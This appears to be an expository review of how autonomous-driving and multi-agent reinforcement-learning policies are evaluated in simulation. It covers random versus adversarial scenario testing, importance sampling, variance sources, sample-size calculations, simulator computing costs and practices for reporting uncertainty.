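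In the Gigaflow simulator, the trained policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, while human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But every vehicle in the Gigaflow test used the same policy, with settings that prioritized safety and less random disturbance than in training. The result therefore shows how well copies of the policy drive together in simulation, and is only weak evidence of how often the policy would crash on a public road.

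Most of these policies also receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, whereas a real car must estimate them from cameras and other sensors. NOMAD also simplifies the car by moving it in small changes of position and direction instead of simulating its tyres and engine. None of these studies tested a policy in a real car, although the Tartu team aims to do so in its own city.

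## Random scenarios compared with deliberate searches for hard ones

A researcher can estimate how often a policy fails by testing it on randomly drawn scenarios and counting the failures, or learn how it fails by searching for scenarios that make it fail.

### Why a search result is not a failure rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks. Falsification looks for any scenario in which the system breaks a safety requirement. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable failure. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails when scenarios occur at their normal frequencies.

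Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely scenarios. Policy A fails in 20 of them, 18 of which are among the 100 where a van pulls out near a bend. Policy B fails in 200 scenarios with nothing obvious in common. In 1,000 random draws, A fails about twice and B about 20 times, which correctly suggests failure rates of 0.2% and 2%.

Suppose a search tries 25 scenarios for each policy, moving towards those that nearly caused a failure. It soon finds the van and makes A fail 15 times, but it finds only five of B's failures because they are scattered. Treating these results as failure rates would give 60% for A and 20% for B. This would overstate A's rate 300-fold and make A look worse than B, although B fails ten times as often.

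A policy can crash far more often in deliberately hard scenarios than in random ones. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested a learned driving policy on a simulated highway where the simulation occasionally made other cars drive dangerously. The policy crashed in 4.6% of 400-metre tests, or about once every 5.4 miles. In ordinary simulated traffic, it crashed about once every 1.54 million miles.

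### Traffic that steers towards a collision

One kind of search changes how other vehicles drive. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method, closed-loop adversarial training, built on MetaDrive. It keeps the first second of a recorded Waymo scene, then gives one other vehicle a new path likely to cause a collision with the car under test.

A network trained to predict traffic proposes 32 paths for that vehicle and gives each a probability. The method compares them with the paths the policy took in its last five runs through the scene. The score of path i is

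score(i) = P_i · Σ_j Q_j · 0.99^k

where P_i is the probability of path i, Q_j is the weight of the policy's own path j, and k is the time step at which the two vehicles first overlap. Pairs that never overlap add nothing.

For example, suppose the policy's five paths have equal weight. A path with a probability of 0.4 that hits none of them scores zero. A path with a probability of 0.05 that hits three of the five at step 30 scores 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.74, or about 0.022. A path with a probability of 0.01 that hits all five at step 20 scores about 0.008. The method chooses the second path, which is dangerous but more probable than the third.

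In 100 test scenes, a trained policy crashed 14% of the time in recorded traffic and 69% after CAT's search for hard scenarios. An older method, STRIVE, made the policy crash 66% of the time but took about two and a half minutes per scene, compared with about three seconds for CAT. CAT's speed lets researchers repeat the search throughout training, so the attacks change as the policy improves.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 400 scenes in four ways and tested them on 100 held-out scenes:

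| Other traffic in training | Crashes in recorded traffic (%) | Crashes in adversarial traffic (%) | Route completed in recorded traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 19.9 | 43.3 | 72.9 |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6 | 30.3 | 62.4 |
| Attacks prepared before training | 17.2 | 37.0 | 68.9 |
| Attacks updated during training (CAT) | 13.4 | 28.2 | 72.5 |

Training with CAT reduced crashes without much loss of progress, whereas training on rule-based attacks made the policy overcautious. The results in recorded traffic are better evidence than those in the adversarial tests, because CAT generated those tests and its policy had trained on similar attacks. CAT's attacks use only one vehicle at a time and never a pedestrian or cyclist.

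*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) applies a similar search to driving models that work from images. MetaDrive records a scene, then reruns it with a more dangerous path for a nearby vehicle, while an image generator supplies the model's camera input.

### Curricula that follow the policy's weaknesses

A curriculum determines which scenarios a policy trains on and when. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replaying recorded traffic, following a curriculum and training against attacks differ mainly in the distribution of training scenarios. It therefore treats that distribution as something to optimise along with the policy.

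*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to CAT that does this by predicting failures. A neural network estimates the policy's chance of success in each scenario, and the policy trains on each scenario in proportion to its estimated chance of failure. If three scenarios have predicted success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%, the policy trains on them about 7%, 36% and 57% of the time.

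On 98 held-out Waymo scenes with recorded traffic, the crash rate was 11.8% with this selection and 14.8% when the team chose at random from the same kinds of scenario. But weighting scenarios only by failure would always give an impossible scenario the highest weight.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) instead uses regret, which is the best possible score in a scenario minus the policy's score. Regret is low in easy scenarios, because the policy already does well, and in impossible ones, because no policy could do better. It is high when the policy fails at something another policy could do. In practice, researchers have to estimate regret because they don't know the best possible score.

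Samvelyan's thesis includes a method for two-player games, first published in *MAESTRO* (2023), that chooses the environment and the opponent together. The thesis illustrates the reason with these regrets:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
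| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A curriculum that picks the environment and the opponent separately, each by average regret, chooses environment 3 and opponent C, a pair with a regret of 0.4. Choosing them together gives environment 1 and opponent A, with a regret of 0.6. The pairing matters because an opponent that attacks head-on, for example, may be difficult only where there is nowhere to hide.

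MAESTRO saves earlier versions of the policy as opponents and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each. It usually picks the opponent whose list contains the highest-regret environment, but every opponent has some chance of being picked. Samvelyan tested it on LaserTag, a maze game in which two agents try to tag each other, and on a two-car racing game. The comparison methods either randomised the environments or selected them by regret, and chose opponents independently of the environment.

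The test used 13 LaserTag levels and 21 Formula 1 tracks, all human-designed and absent from training, with opponents trained by the other methods. MAESTRO's policies did best in both games and beat specialists trained only on the test level or track for the same number of updates. Like the Neural MMO competition, this test changes both the environment and the opponents without separating their effects, and its games involve no cooperation.

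The thesis also uses regret to test a policy that has finished training. TiZero, a football policy for teams of 11, had trained for 45 days and beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. A search that keeps only the worst case may find the same mistake repeatedly, so Samvelyan divided the pitch into 160 areas and, for each area, searched for a difficult starting position with the ball there. The search made small changes to the players' positions, kept those that raised regret, and compared TiZero with 51 other policies, mostly its own earlier versions.

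In the positions the search found, these usually weaker policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to offside players, shot into its own goal, and failed to stop opponents who ran slowly. But in random positions TiZero did slightly better than the other policies on average, so random testing would have given little sign of these faults.

### Rewarding agents for making others uncertain

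*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) builds the search for hard scenarios into self-play. One network controls all 32 agents in each Waymo training scene. In every episode, a random half are "probing" agents, which earn extra reward for making their neighbours uncertain. The rest, called neutral agents, earn reward only for driving. A number in the network's input indicates each agent's role.

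To measure uncertainty, the team runs the network five times on the same observation, randomly switching off different parts of it each time. If the five answers disagree, the policy probably hasn't learned what to do there. The measure is

uncertainty = SD(V₁, …, V₅) + [H(average of π₁, …, π₅) − average of H(π₁), …, H(π₅)]

V_k is the reward the network expects in run k, and π_k is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible actions. SD is the standard deviation, and H is entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread.

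If all five runs give braking and accelerating a 50% chance each, the part in square brackets is zero, because the runs give the same probabilities. If three runs give braking a 100% chance and the other two give accelerating a 100% chance, it is about 0.67.

At each step, a probing agent's extra reward is the average change in uncertainty among its three nearest neighbours. If the reward were the level of uncertainty instead, the agent could collect it by driving up to agents that were already uncertain. As the neutral agents learn to handle a situation, it stops making them uncertain, so the probing agents have to find another.

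Training lasted 1.5 billion steps. All agents learned ordinary driving for the first half, and then the probing reward gradually rose to its full value. The baseline was self-play with PPO for the same number of steps, without probing agents, role signals or the random switching-off. The team trained each method with four seeds and made every agent neutral for testing.

The table lists results for ordinary self-play first and with probing agents second. Argoverse 2 is another dataset of recorded traffic, and neither method trained on it or on nuPlan.

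| Test scenes | Score (%) | Goals reached (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, held out | 99.29 / 99.41 | 99.64 / 99.72 | 1.92 / 2.25 |
| nuPlan | 97.97 / 99.12 | 98.27 / 99.24 | 9.61 / 9.53 |
| Argoverse 2 | 78.03 / 82.39 | 89.33 / 93.05 | 9.66 / 9.84 |

The share of nuPlan runs that did not get a full score fell by more than half, from 2.03% to 0.88%. The improvement on Argoverse 2 was larger in percentage points but less certain, because the baseline's score there had a spread of 2.79 points across seeds.

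The results are good evidence that the policy reached more goals in unfamiliar datasets, but not that it drove more safely. Collision rates barely changed on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 and rose slightly on Waymo. The paper defines the score as the percentage of runs that reach the goal without a collision. If 9.53% of nuPlan runs had a collision, the score could not exceed 90.47%, so the reported score of 99.12% must rely on a different way of counting collisions.

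In the nuPlan and Argoverse 2 tests, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. This raised every policy's collision rate, and the results are weak evidence of how the policies would drive among vehicles that react.

Further experiments on Waymo suggest that the probing reward caused the improvement there. Adding only the random switching-off to ordinary self-play lowered the score to 98.50%. Agents given the probing reward without assigned roles scored 99.18%, also below the baseline. Marvi and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons on nuPlan or Argoverse 2, where the gains were largest.

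### Impossible, unrealistic and rare cases

A common objection to adversarial searches is that they can produce crashes no driver could avoid. Training on such cases teaches a policy little, because every action leads to a crash, and it may make the policy overcautious.

Mei and colleagues respond by testing each attack with a rule-based expert driver, then retraining the attack generator to favor paths that the expert can survive while still making good progress. Retraining reduced unsolvable cases from 606 (about 4% of the total) to 20 (0.1%). The attacks remained dangerous, and the vehicles still came within about 0.6 seconds of a collision on average.

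However, the expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so it may escape situations that a driver without this knowledge could not. A case that defeats the expert may still be solvable, as may satellite starts that every available policy fails. The benefit for training is also uncertain, because replacing CAT's attacks with solvable ones lowered the crash rate in recorded traffic from 16.0% to 14.8%, a difference smaller than the spread between training runs.

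A solvable attack can still be unrealistic. *RCG* (2025) criticises CAT and a similar method, SEAL, for focusing so heavily on near-collisions or on disrupting the ego vehicle that the attackers often behave unrealistically. CAT's formula penalises unlikely paths, but a very high chance of collision can outweigh the penalty. RCG instead bases its attacks on the structure of real crashes.

Random draws avoid these problems if the distribution is realistic, but they can miss rare failures. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe this as a central obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. In the highway study by Feng, Yan and colleagues, neither of the two policies tested crashed in 2,000 km of ordinary simulated traffic. A random test of a fairly safe policy may therefore need an impractical number of draws. A search needs fewer, but finding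 no failures doesn't prove there are none.

### Combining the two

Researchers can use a search to decide where to test and then correct for having tested there more often. In the example of policy A, they could run 500 tests on the 100 van scenarios and 500 on the other 9,900. A fails in 18% of the first group and about 0.02% of the second. Weighting each group by its normal frequency gives

0.01 × 18% + 0.99 × 0.02% ≈ 0.2%

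which is the correct failure rate. The tests would also produce about 90 failures to study, compared with about two from 1,000 ordinary random draws.

Importance sampling applies the same correction to each test separately. If scenario x has probability p(x) in normal conditions and q(x) in the test, then over n tests

failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ fail(x) · p(x) / q(x)

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a dangerous cut-in normally occurs in one scenario in 10,000 but the test includes it in one in ten, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

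*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used importance sampling to estimate a driving system's accident rate on a highway 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary random draws. Feng, Yan and colleagues achieved a much larger speedup by changing only the moves that mattered most. At each moment, their method scores each possible move by multiplying how often drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. It then makes high-scoring moves more frequent for the most critical vehicle and leaves the other vehicles' behavior unchanged.

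The method changed less than 2% of nearby vehicles' moves. After weighting, the estimate of the learned policy's accident rate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic and took about 23,000 tests instead of 141 million. An error in the team's model of ordinary traffic would affect both accident rates.

Newer methods are meant to make this approach work for more kinds of system. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) chose disturbances based on the system's current state and estimated failure probability more accurately than earlier methods on four test systems. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) shows that the same process used to estimate failure probability can also find failures and identify the most likely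 one.

The correction works only if every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the test. Feng, Yan and colleagues ensure this by sometimes drawing the critical vehicle's move from normal driving. CAT always picks the highest-scoring path, so researchers can't use weighting to turn its crash rate into a normal failure rate. They can still use CAT to find failures and train on them, then measure the new policy's failure rate on fresh random scenarios.

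## The variance and computing cost of random scenarios, and why researchers accept them

A policy's measured success rate changes when researchers draw new random scenarios or train the policy again. Reducing this uncertainty takes more simulation, and the amount depends on whether the uncertainty comes from the scenarios or the training.

### Four sources of variance

Suppose a team trains K policies with the same method but different training seeds, then runs each one E times in each of the same M scenarios. Four things make the average success rate uncertain:

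| Source | Symbol | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Some training runs produce better policies than others | σ_T² | More training runs |
| Some scenarios are harder for every policy | σ_S² | More scenarios |
| A scenario that defeats one policy may be easy for another (the interaction) | σ_TS² | More training runs or more scenarios |
| The same policy may succeed once and fail the next time in the same scenario | σ_E² | More training runs, scenarios or repeats |

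The variance of the average is

variance = σ_T²/K + σ_S²/M + σ_TS²/(K·M) + σ_E²/(K·M·E)

and its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

Repeating episodes reduces only the last term. Repeats add nothing for a deterministic policy in BSK-RL, but they help a little in MetaDrive when the traffic changes between resets.

For a policy that succeeds 80% of the time, the variance of a single outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Suppose training runs account for 0.0016 of this (a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs), scenarios for 0.07, the interaction for 0.04 and chance within an episode for the remaining 0.0484. The formula then gives these standard errors:

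| Training runs | Scenarios | Episodes in each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 200 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 |

The team can reduce its standard error most by adding scenarios when it has 100, but by adding training runs when it has 1,000. With only five runs, the standard error can't fall below 1.8 points, however many scenarios the team uses.

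Training a policy takes much more computation than testing it, though. If a training run takes 10 million steps, as PPO's longest runs did in the PGDrive experiment, and a test episode takes 1,000, testing five policies on 2,000 scenarios instead of 1,000 adds 5 million steps. Training five more policies and testing each on 1,000 scenarios adds 55 million.

In published results, most of the variance can come from either differences between training runs or the small number of test episodes. Mean-field PPO's success rate at the MetaDrive tollgate was 48.6%, with a spread of 32.8 points between training runs, so more test episodes would hardly have helped. The SMARTS scores were averages over only 10 episodes. At a success rate of 80%, 10 independent episodes give a standard error of nearly 13 points.

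Which variance terms matter also depends on the question the test is meant to answer. A researcher who says that one training method is better than another has to account for the variation between training runs, but a company that plans to use one finished policy can ignore it.

### How many scenarios a test needs

For one finished policy with a success rate p, tested once in each of n independent scenarios, the standard error is

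√(p · (1 − p) / n)

If a policy succeeds in 80% of 100 scenarios, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 72% to 88%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many scenarios, so reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600.

Small differences between policies take many more. To distinguish success rates p₁ and p₂, each policy needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

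scenarios. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling 80% from 82% takes about 6,000 scenarios per policy.

This assumes that each policy faces different scenarios. If both face the same scenarios, only those where one succeeds and the other fails provide evidence about which is better. Suppose the two policies have the same outcome in 90% of scenarios, the first alone succeeds in 4%, and the second alone succeeds in 6%. The success rates still differ by two percentage points, but about 2,000 shared scenarios are enough to detect the difference.

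These calculations count each scenario, not each vehicle, as one observation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to define this unit of analysis before they calculate anything. For example, 100 episodes with 40 cars each give 4,000 outcomes, but outcomes within an episode are not independent, because one crash can block the road for every car. If the correlation between cars in the same episode is 0.1, the 4,000 outcomes carry about as much information as 816 independent ones. At 80% success, the standard error is then 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 if all the cars were treated as independent.

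Rare failures need the largest tests. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

so a test with no failures shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 scenarios without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the test then needs about 47,000 scenarios. A directed search finds failures with fewer runs but can't give this kind of bound.

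The same rule applies to distance. The Gigaflow policy averages one incident per 3 million km in simulation. A test would have to cover about 9 million km without a failure to show that a policy's incident rate is lower than that.

### From scenarios to computing hours

Li and colleagues reported that MetaDrive ran at 300 steps a second with one learning vehicle and 10 rule-driven ones, and at 60 with 40 learning vehicles. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, 30,000 episodes take about 28 hours at the faster speed and 139 hours at the slower one.

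These times are for one copy of the simulator. Researchers can run more than 100 copies in parallel, so with enough processors the longer test could take less than two hours. The total computing would stay the same.

Training time adds up faster because each training seed needs a full run. The PGDrive experiment trained PPO on seven sets of roads, with five seeds each and up to 10 million steps per run. At 300 steps a second, those 35 runs would take up to 324 hours on one copy of MetaDrive, not counting the time spent updating the neural network.

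Testing in BSK-RL also takes less computing time than training. Stephenson and Schaub trained their scanning satellite at 103,000 steps per core-hour (one processor core working for one hour), so the 50 million steps took about 485 core-hours. The simulator covered 165.5 days of satellite time per core-hour, though more complex missions run more slowly. At that rate, 30,000 test episodes of five orbits would take about 60 core-hours, an eighth of the time needed to train the policy once.

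Newer driving simulators are much faster because they run thousands of scenes in parallel and use graphics processors (GPUs) for the simulation, the learning or both. Their developers usually count agent-steps, where one step for 40 cars counts as 40. The results depend heavily on what the count includes, as four figures for GPUDrive show:

- Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues (2024), in *GPUDrive*, reported a peak of 2.3 million agent-steps a second, counting every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian.
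- On randomly chosen Waymo scenes, they reached about 200,000 when they counted only agents that had to move to reach their goals.
- Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PufferDrive 2.0*, measured 50,000 on a consumer GPU with the policy learning at the same time.
- Wu and colleagues measured 11,000 on a consumer GPU with their own setup.

The last two are more useful for planning an experiment, because researchers have to train a policy as well as run it. Cornelisse's and Wu's teams both report 320,000 agent-steps a second for PufferDrive, GPUDrive's successor, on a consumer GPU. Wu's team also measured 745,000 for PufferDrive on a server GPU, and 1.3 million for its own simulator, TerraZero.

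At 320,000 agent-steps a second, 30,000 episodes with 40 cars and 1,000 steps each would take about an hour, compared with 139 hours on one copy of MetaDrive. The two tests wouldn't be equivalent, because MetaDrive simulates a car's wheels and suspension in more detail.

Computing time also depends on hardware. PufferDrive can simulate more than a million steps a second, but Marvi and colleagues trained with it at about 46,000 steps a second on an older GPU, so each run of 1.5 billion steps took about nine hours.

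At the largest scale, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that Gigaflow simulates and learns from 7.2 million km of driving an hour on an eight-GPU machine. At that rate, the 9 million km test would take about an hour and a quarter. Gigaflow's 4.4 billion state transitions an hour come to about 1.2 million a second, but Wu and colleagues list its speed as 530,000 agent-steps a second, so the two figures may count different things.

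Random scenes can slow a simulator down. Kazemkhani and colleagues found that GPUDrive's speed depends on how much the number of agents varies between the scenes it runs together. In their sample, scenes averaged 10.8 agents that needed to move, with a standard deviation of 9.3. They suggest choosing crowded scenes to raise speed. This is reasonable for training, but in a test it would replace the ordinary mix of traffic with a denser one.

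### Why a precise answer can be the wrong one

Measuring a policy's success rate precisely on one fixed scenario takes little computing. If a policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 attempts on one road, the standard error for that road is only 0.3 points. But as an estimate for roads in general, the test covers only one scenario (M = 1). The scenario term in the earlier example then leaves a standard error of about 26 points, however often the team repeats the test.

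The choice of scenarios can also change which method appears best. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed published results from combat tasks based on the video game StarCraft. Across all 14 maps, an algorithm called QMIX did better than one called VDN. On a subset of six maps, a typical number for papers in the field, the two did not differ in performance, and VDN learned from less experience. A researcher could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing the maps after seeing the results.

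The spread between scenarios is also useful. Suppose two policies both succeed 80% of the time. One has an 80% chance of success in every scenario, so avoiding particular scenarios wouldn't make it more reliable. The other always succeeds in four-fifths of scenarios and always fails in the rest. An engineer can look for what those failures have in common, then retrain the policy or keep it away from those conditions.

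A test with one episode per scenario can't distinguish these two policies, since both would succeed in about 80 of 100 scenarios. Repeating each scenario a few times does little to make the average more precise, but it can show whether failures are concentrated in particular scenarios.

### Objections to the cost

Testing on random scenarios uses computing that could go to training runs, but usually not much, because an episode takes far less computing than a training run. Training on more varied scenarios doesn't necessarily take more steps. The PGDrive policies trained on 1,000 roads had the same step budget as those trained on one.

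Training a policy to a fixed success rate takes longer with more scenarios, but the time grows more slowly than the number of scenarios. Kazemkhani and colleagues trained policies in GPUDrive until they reached 95% of their goals, which took about 64 minutes with 32 scenarios and about 200 minutes with 1,024. Thirty-two times as many scenarios took only about three times as long, presumably because much of what a policy learns in one scenario is useful in others.

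Faster simulators make it easier to do both. Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues report that training on 10,000 Waymo scenes takes about 15 minutes with PufferDrive, down from 24 hours with GPUDrive. At that speed, ten training runs would take two and a half hours. But researchers can also use the extra speed for larger experiments. Wu and colleagues trained their main driving policy on 16 server GPUs and report benchmark scores from a single trained policy.

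Another objection is that random scenarios make methods harder to compare. Two papers may use different scenarios, and the variation between scenarios may hide a small improvement. Gorsane and colleagues acknowledge that procedural generation can make progress harder to track, and they recommend fixed sets of tasks in some cases, preferably chosen by the simulator's designers.

Randomly generated scenarios can still form a fixed test set. Designers can generate thousands of them once and publish the seeds and simulator version so that everyone uses the same set. However, researchers gradually tune their methods to a public set. By 2021, the best published win rates on most of the popular StarCraft maps were at or near 100%, and Gorsane and colleagues ask how far the field had overfitted to them. A second set of fresh scenarios, used only for the final test, would help detect such overfitting.

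The most serious objection is that the generated scenarios may not match the conditions where people will use the policy. Testing on a million MetaDrive roads would give a very precise estimate of the success rate on MetaDrive roads, but the standard error wouldn't account for how those roads differ from real ones. In the 2021 experiments, training on more generated roads did not improve performance in Waymo scenes.

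Reporting results by scenario type lets researchers partly correct for differences between the generated mix of scenarios and the real one. Suppose a policy succeeds in 50% of junction scenarios and 90% of all others. If a quarter of the generated scenarios are junctions, its overall success rate is 80%. In a city where half the scenarios are junctions, we would expect 70%. This correction works only for conditions that the generator can produce, and it assumes that a generated junction is about as difficult as a real one. Researchers still need recorded scenes or other outside tests to check that assumption.

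The mismatch is worse with a fixed scenario, since one road is even less likely to represent a city. Researchers therefore have reason to improve the distribution of scenarios rather than return to a single one.

### Getting more from the same computing budget

The cheapest improvement is to test competing methods on the same scenario seeds. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the results of two methods from the same seed, and n is the number of seeds, then

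variance of the paired difference = variance with independent seeds − (2/n) · Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The covariance is positive when seeds that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If the two methods' results have similar spreads and a correlation of ρ, r paired runs estimate the difference between the methods about as precisely as r/(1 − ρ) independent runs.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) measured this in a simulated economy of 100 households. It compared learned government policies with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds, each of which fixed the randomness in both training and the simulated economy. The correlations between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Even at the lowest correlation, each paired run gave about as much precision as three unpaired runs.

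When training aimed for both economic output and equality, a basic income lowered the measure of wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, which is clear evidence of a reduction. Treating the same 44 runs as independent widened the interval, which then ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and included zero.

Driving experiments may gain less from sharing training seeds than Sharma's did. Sharma compared two versions of one system, whereas two different learning algorithms may respond to the same seed in unrelated ways. If their results are negatively correlated, pairing makes the comparison less precise. Sharing test scenarios is safer because a difficult junction is likely to be difficult for most policies. Researchers must also check that the same seed always produces the same traffic.

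A team can also give each training run its own set of scenarios and reuse those sets across methods, so that the first runs of methods A and B share one set, the second runs share another, and so on. The scenario term for each method then falls from σ_S²/M to σ_S²/(K·M). In the earlier example with five runs and 100 scenarios each, this lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.5 with no extra simulation, but the team can no longer compare individual training runs on equal terms.

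Stratified sampling fixes how many scenarios of each type the test includes. In the junction example, 100 random scenarios might include 18 junctions or 32, and the overall score would shift with that number. Using exactly 25 lowers the standard error from 4.0 points to 3.6. The benefit is larger for rare types. If 1% of scenarios involve a broken-down car on a bend, a random test of 1,000 includes about 10 of them, too few to measure performance on that type reliably. The team can run 200 instead and give them a total weight of 1% in the overall score.

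Researchers should choose these types before they see the results. If they compare two equally good policies on 20 types, they can expect about one difference to look significant at the 5% level by chance.

Simpler rendering also saves computing. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* explains that simulators with realistic images, such as CARLA, are less suitable for large-scale reinforcement learning because they are relatively slow. Object-level simulators instead give the policy the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. According to Wu and colleagues, rendering limits image-based simulators to tens of frames a second. At 30 frames a second, 30 million steps would take more than 11 days, compared with 28 hours at MetaDrive's speed.

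Running scenarios at the object level saves computation but doesn't test perception, so a team could run most scenarios that way and repeat a smaller, stratified sample with images.

### Reporting uncertainty over training runs

Testing on more scenarios can't replace a confidence interval over training runs. The usual 95% interval extends about 1.6 between-run standard deviations on either side of the average with four runs, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

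The ordinary self-play policies of Marvi and colleagues averaged 78.03% on Argoverse 2, with a standard deviation of 2.79 points over four training seeds. The 95% confidence interval for that average is about 73.6% to 82.5%. The new method's average of 82.39% lies just inside it, so the improvement is plausible but uncertain. Ten training runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to about 76.0% to 80.0%.

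Reporting only averages can be misleading. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Agarwal and colleagues on a set of Atari games. With five runs per game, comparing only the averages made a useless change look like an improvement about half the time. When the researchers accounted for uncertainty, several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results, so one extreme run has little effect. They calculate its confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the existing results and measuring how much the average changes.

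For safety, however, the bottom quarter of runs may matter most. Suppose six of eight training runs produce policies that succeed 90% of the time, and the other two produce policies that succeed 20% and 15% of the time. The ordinary mean is 72%, but the interquartile mean, which leaves out the two worst runs, is 90%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends also reporting the worst case and the average of the worst results when safety matters.

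### From the 2022 protocol to current practice

Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, published between 2016 and 2022. About a third gave no measure of uncertainty, and many left out how many evaluation runs they had used. The team proposed a standard protocol with these defaults:

- Train each method 10 times, for 2 million steps each time.
- Test it for 32 episodes after every 10,000 steps.
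- Test the best policy found in training for another 320 episodes.
- Report the interquartile mean across tasks, with a 95% bootstrap interval.

The larger final test matters because the best score out of many small tests is partly luck. At 80% success, the standard error is 7 percentage points with 32 independent episodes and 2.2 with 320. Even 320 episodes are too few to detect a two-point difference or a rare failure. Episodes on one fixed map also provide no information about other maps, so the authors recommend environments that test generalisation.

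Recent studies follow the 2022 protocol only in part, and CAMAR comes closest. Pshenitsyn and colleagues based CAMAR's evaluation on that protocol, added tests on new maps and reported interquartile means with 95% intervals. They trained 532 models and evaluated them on 5,184 tasks with 1,000 episodes each, which took about 1,000 hours on one server GPU.

Other studies use fewer training runs than the protocol recommends. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on multi-agent learning, used five seeds and reported standard deviations. Marvi and colleagues used four seeds, but tested on 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes. With so many scenes, variation between them adds at most half a percentage point to the standard error, and most of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from the small number of training runs. At nine hours per run, 10 runs per method would have taken 90 hours instead of 36.

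Wu and colleagues report a score of 70.87 on the 80 scenarios of InterPlan's official set and 71.31 on a larger set of 335. With 80 independent scenarios, the standard error of such a score could be as high as 5 points. It is reassuring that the two scores agree closely, but both come from the same trained policy, so they don't measure how much the score would change with another training run.

Their comparison of training cities used about 100 scenarios for each combination of training source and test location. They describe these results as suitable for relative comparisons only. The standard error of an average over five locations could be up to 2 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst training sources. The experiment is good evidence against a large loss in new cities but can't rule out a small one.

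These papers are too few to show how common each practice is. Sharma notes that running each method on independent seeds remains common in benchmark studies, including those of multi-agent learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping training curves separate from final tests, and its sample code tests one trained policy over several random seeds and scenarios. To also measure the variation between training runs, a team would have to repeat that test on the policy from each run.
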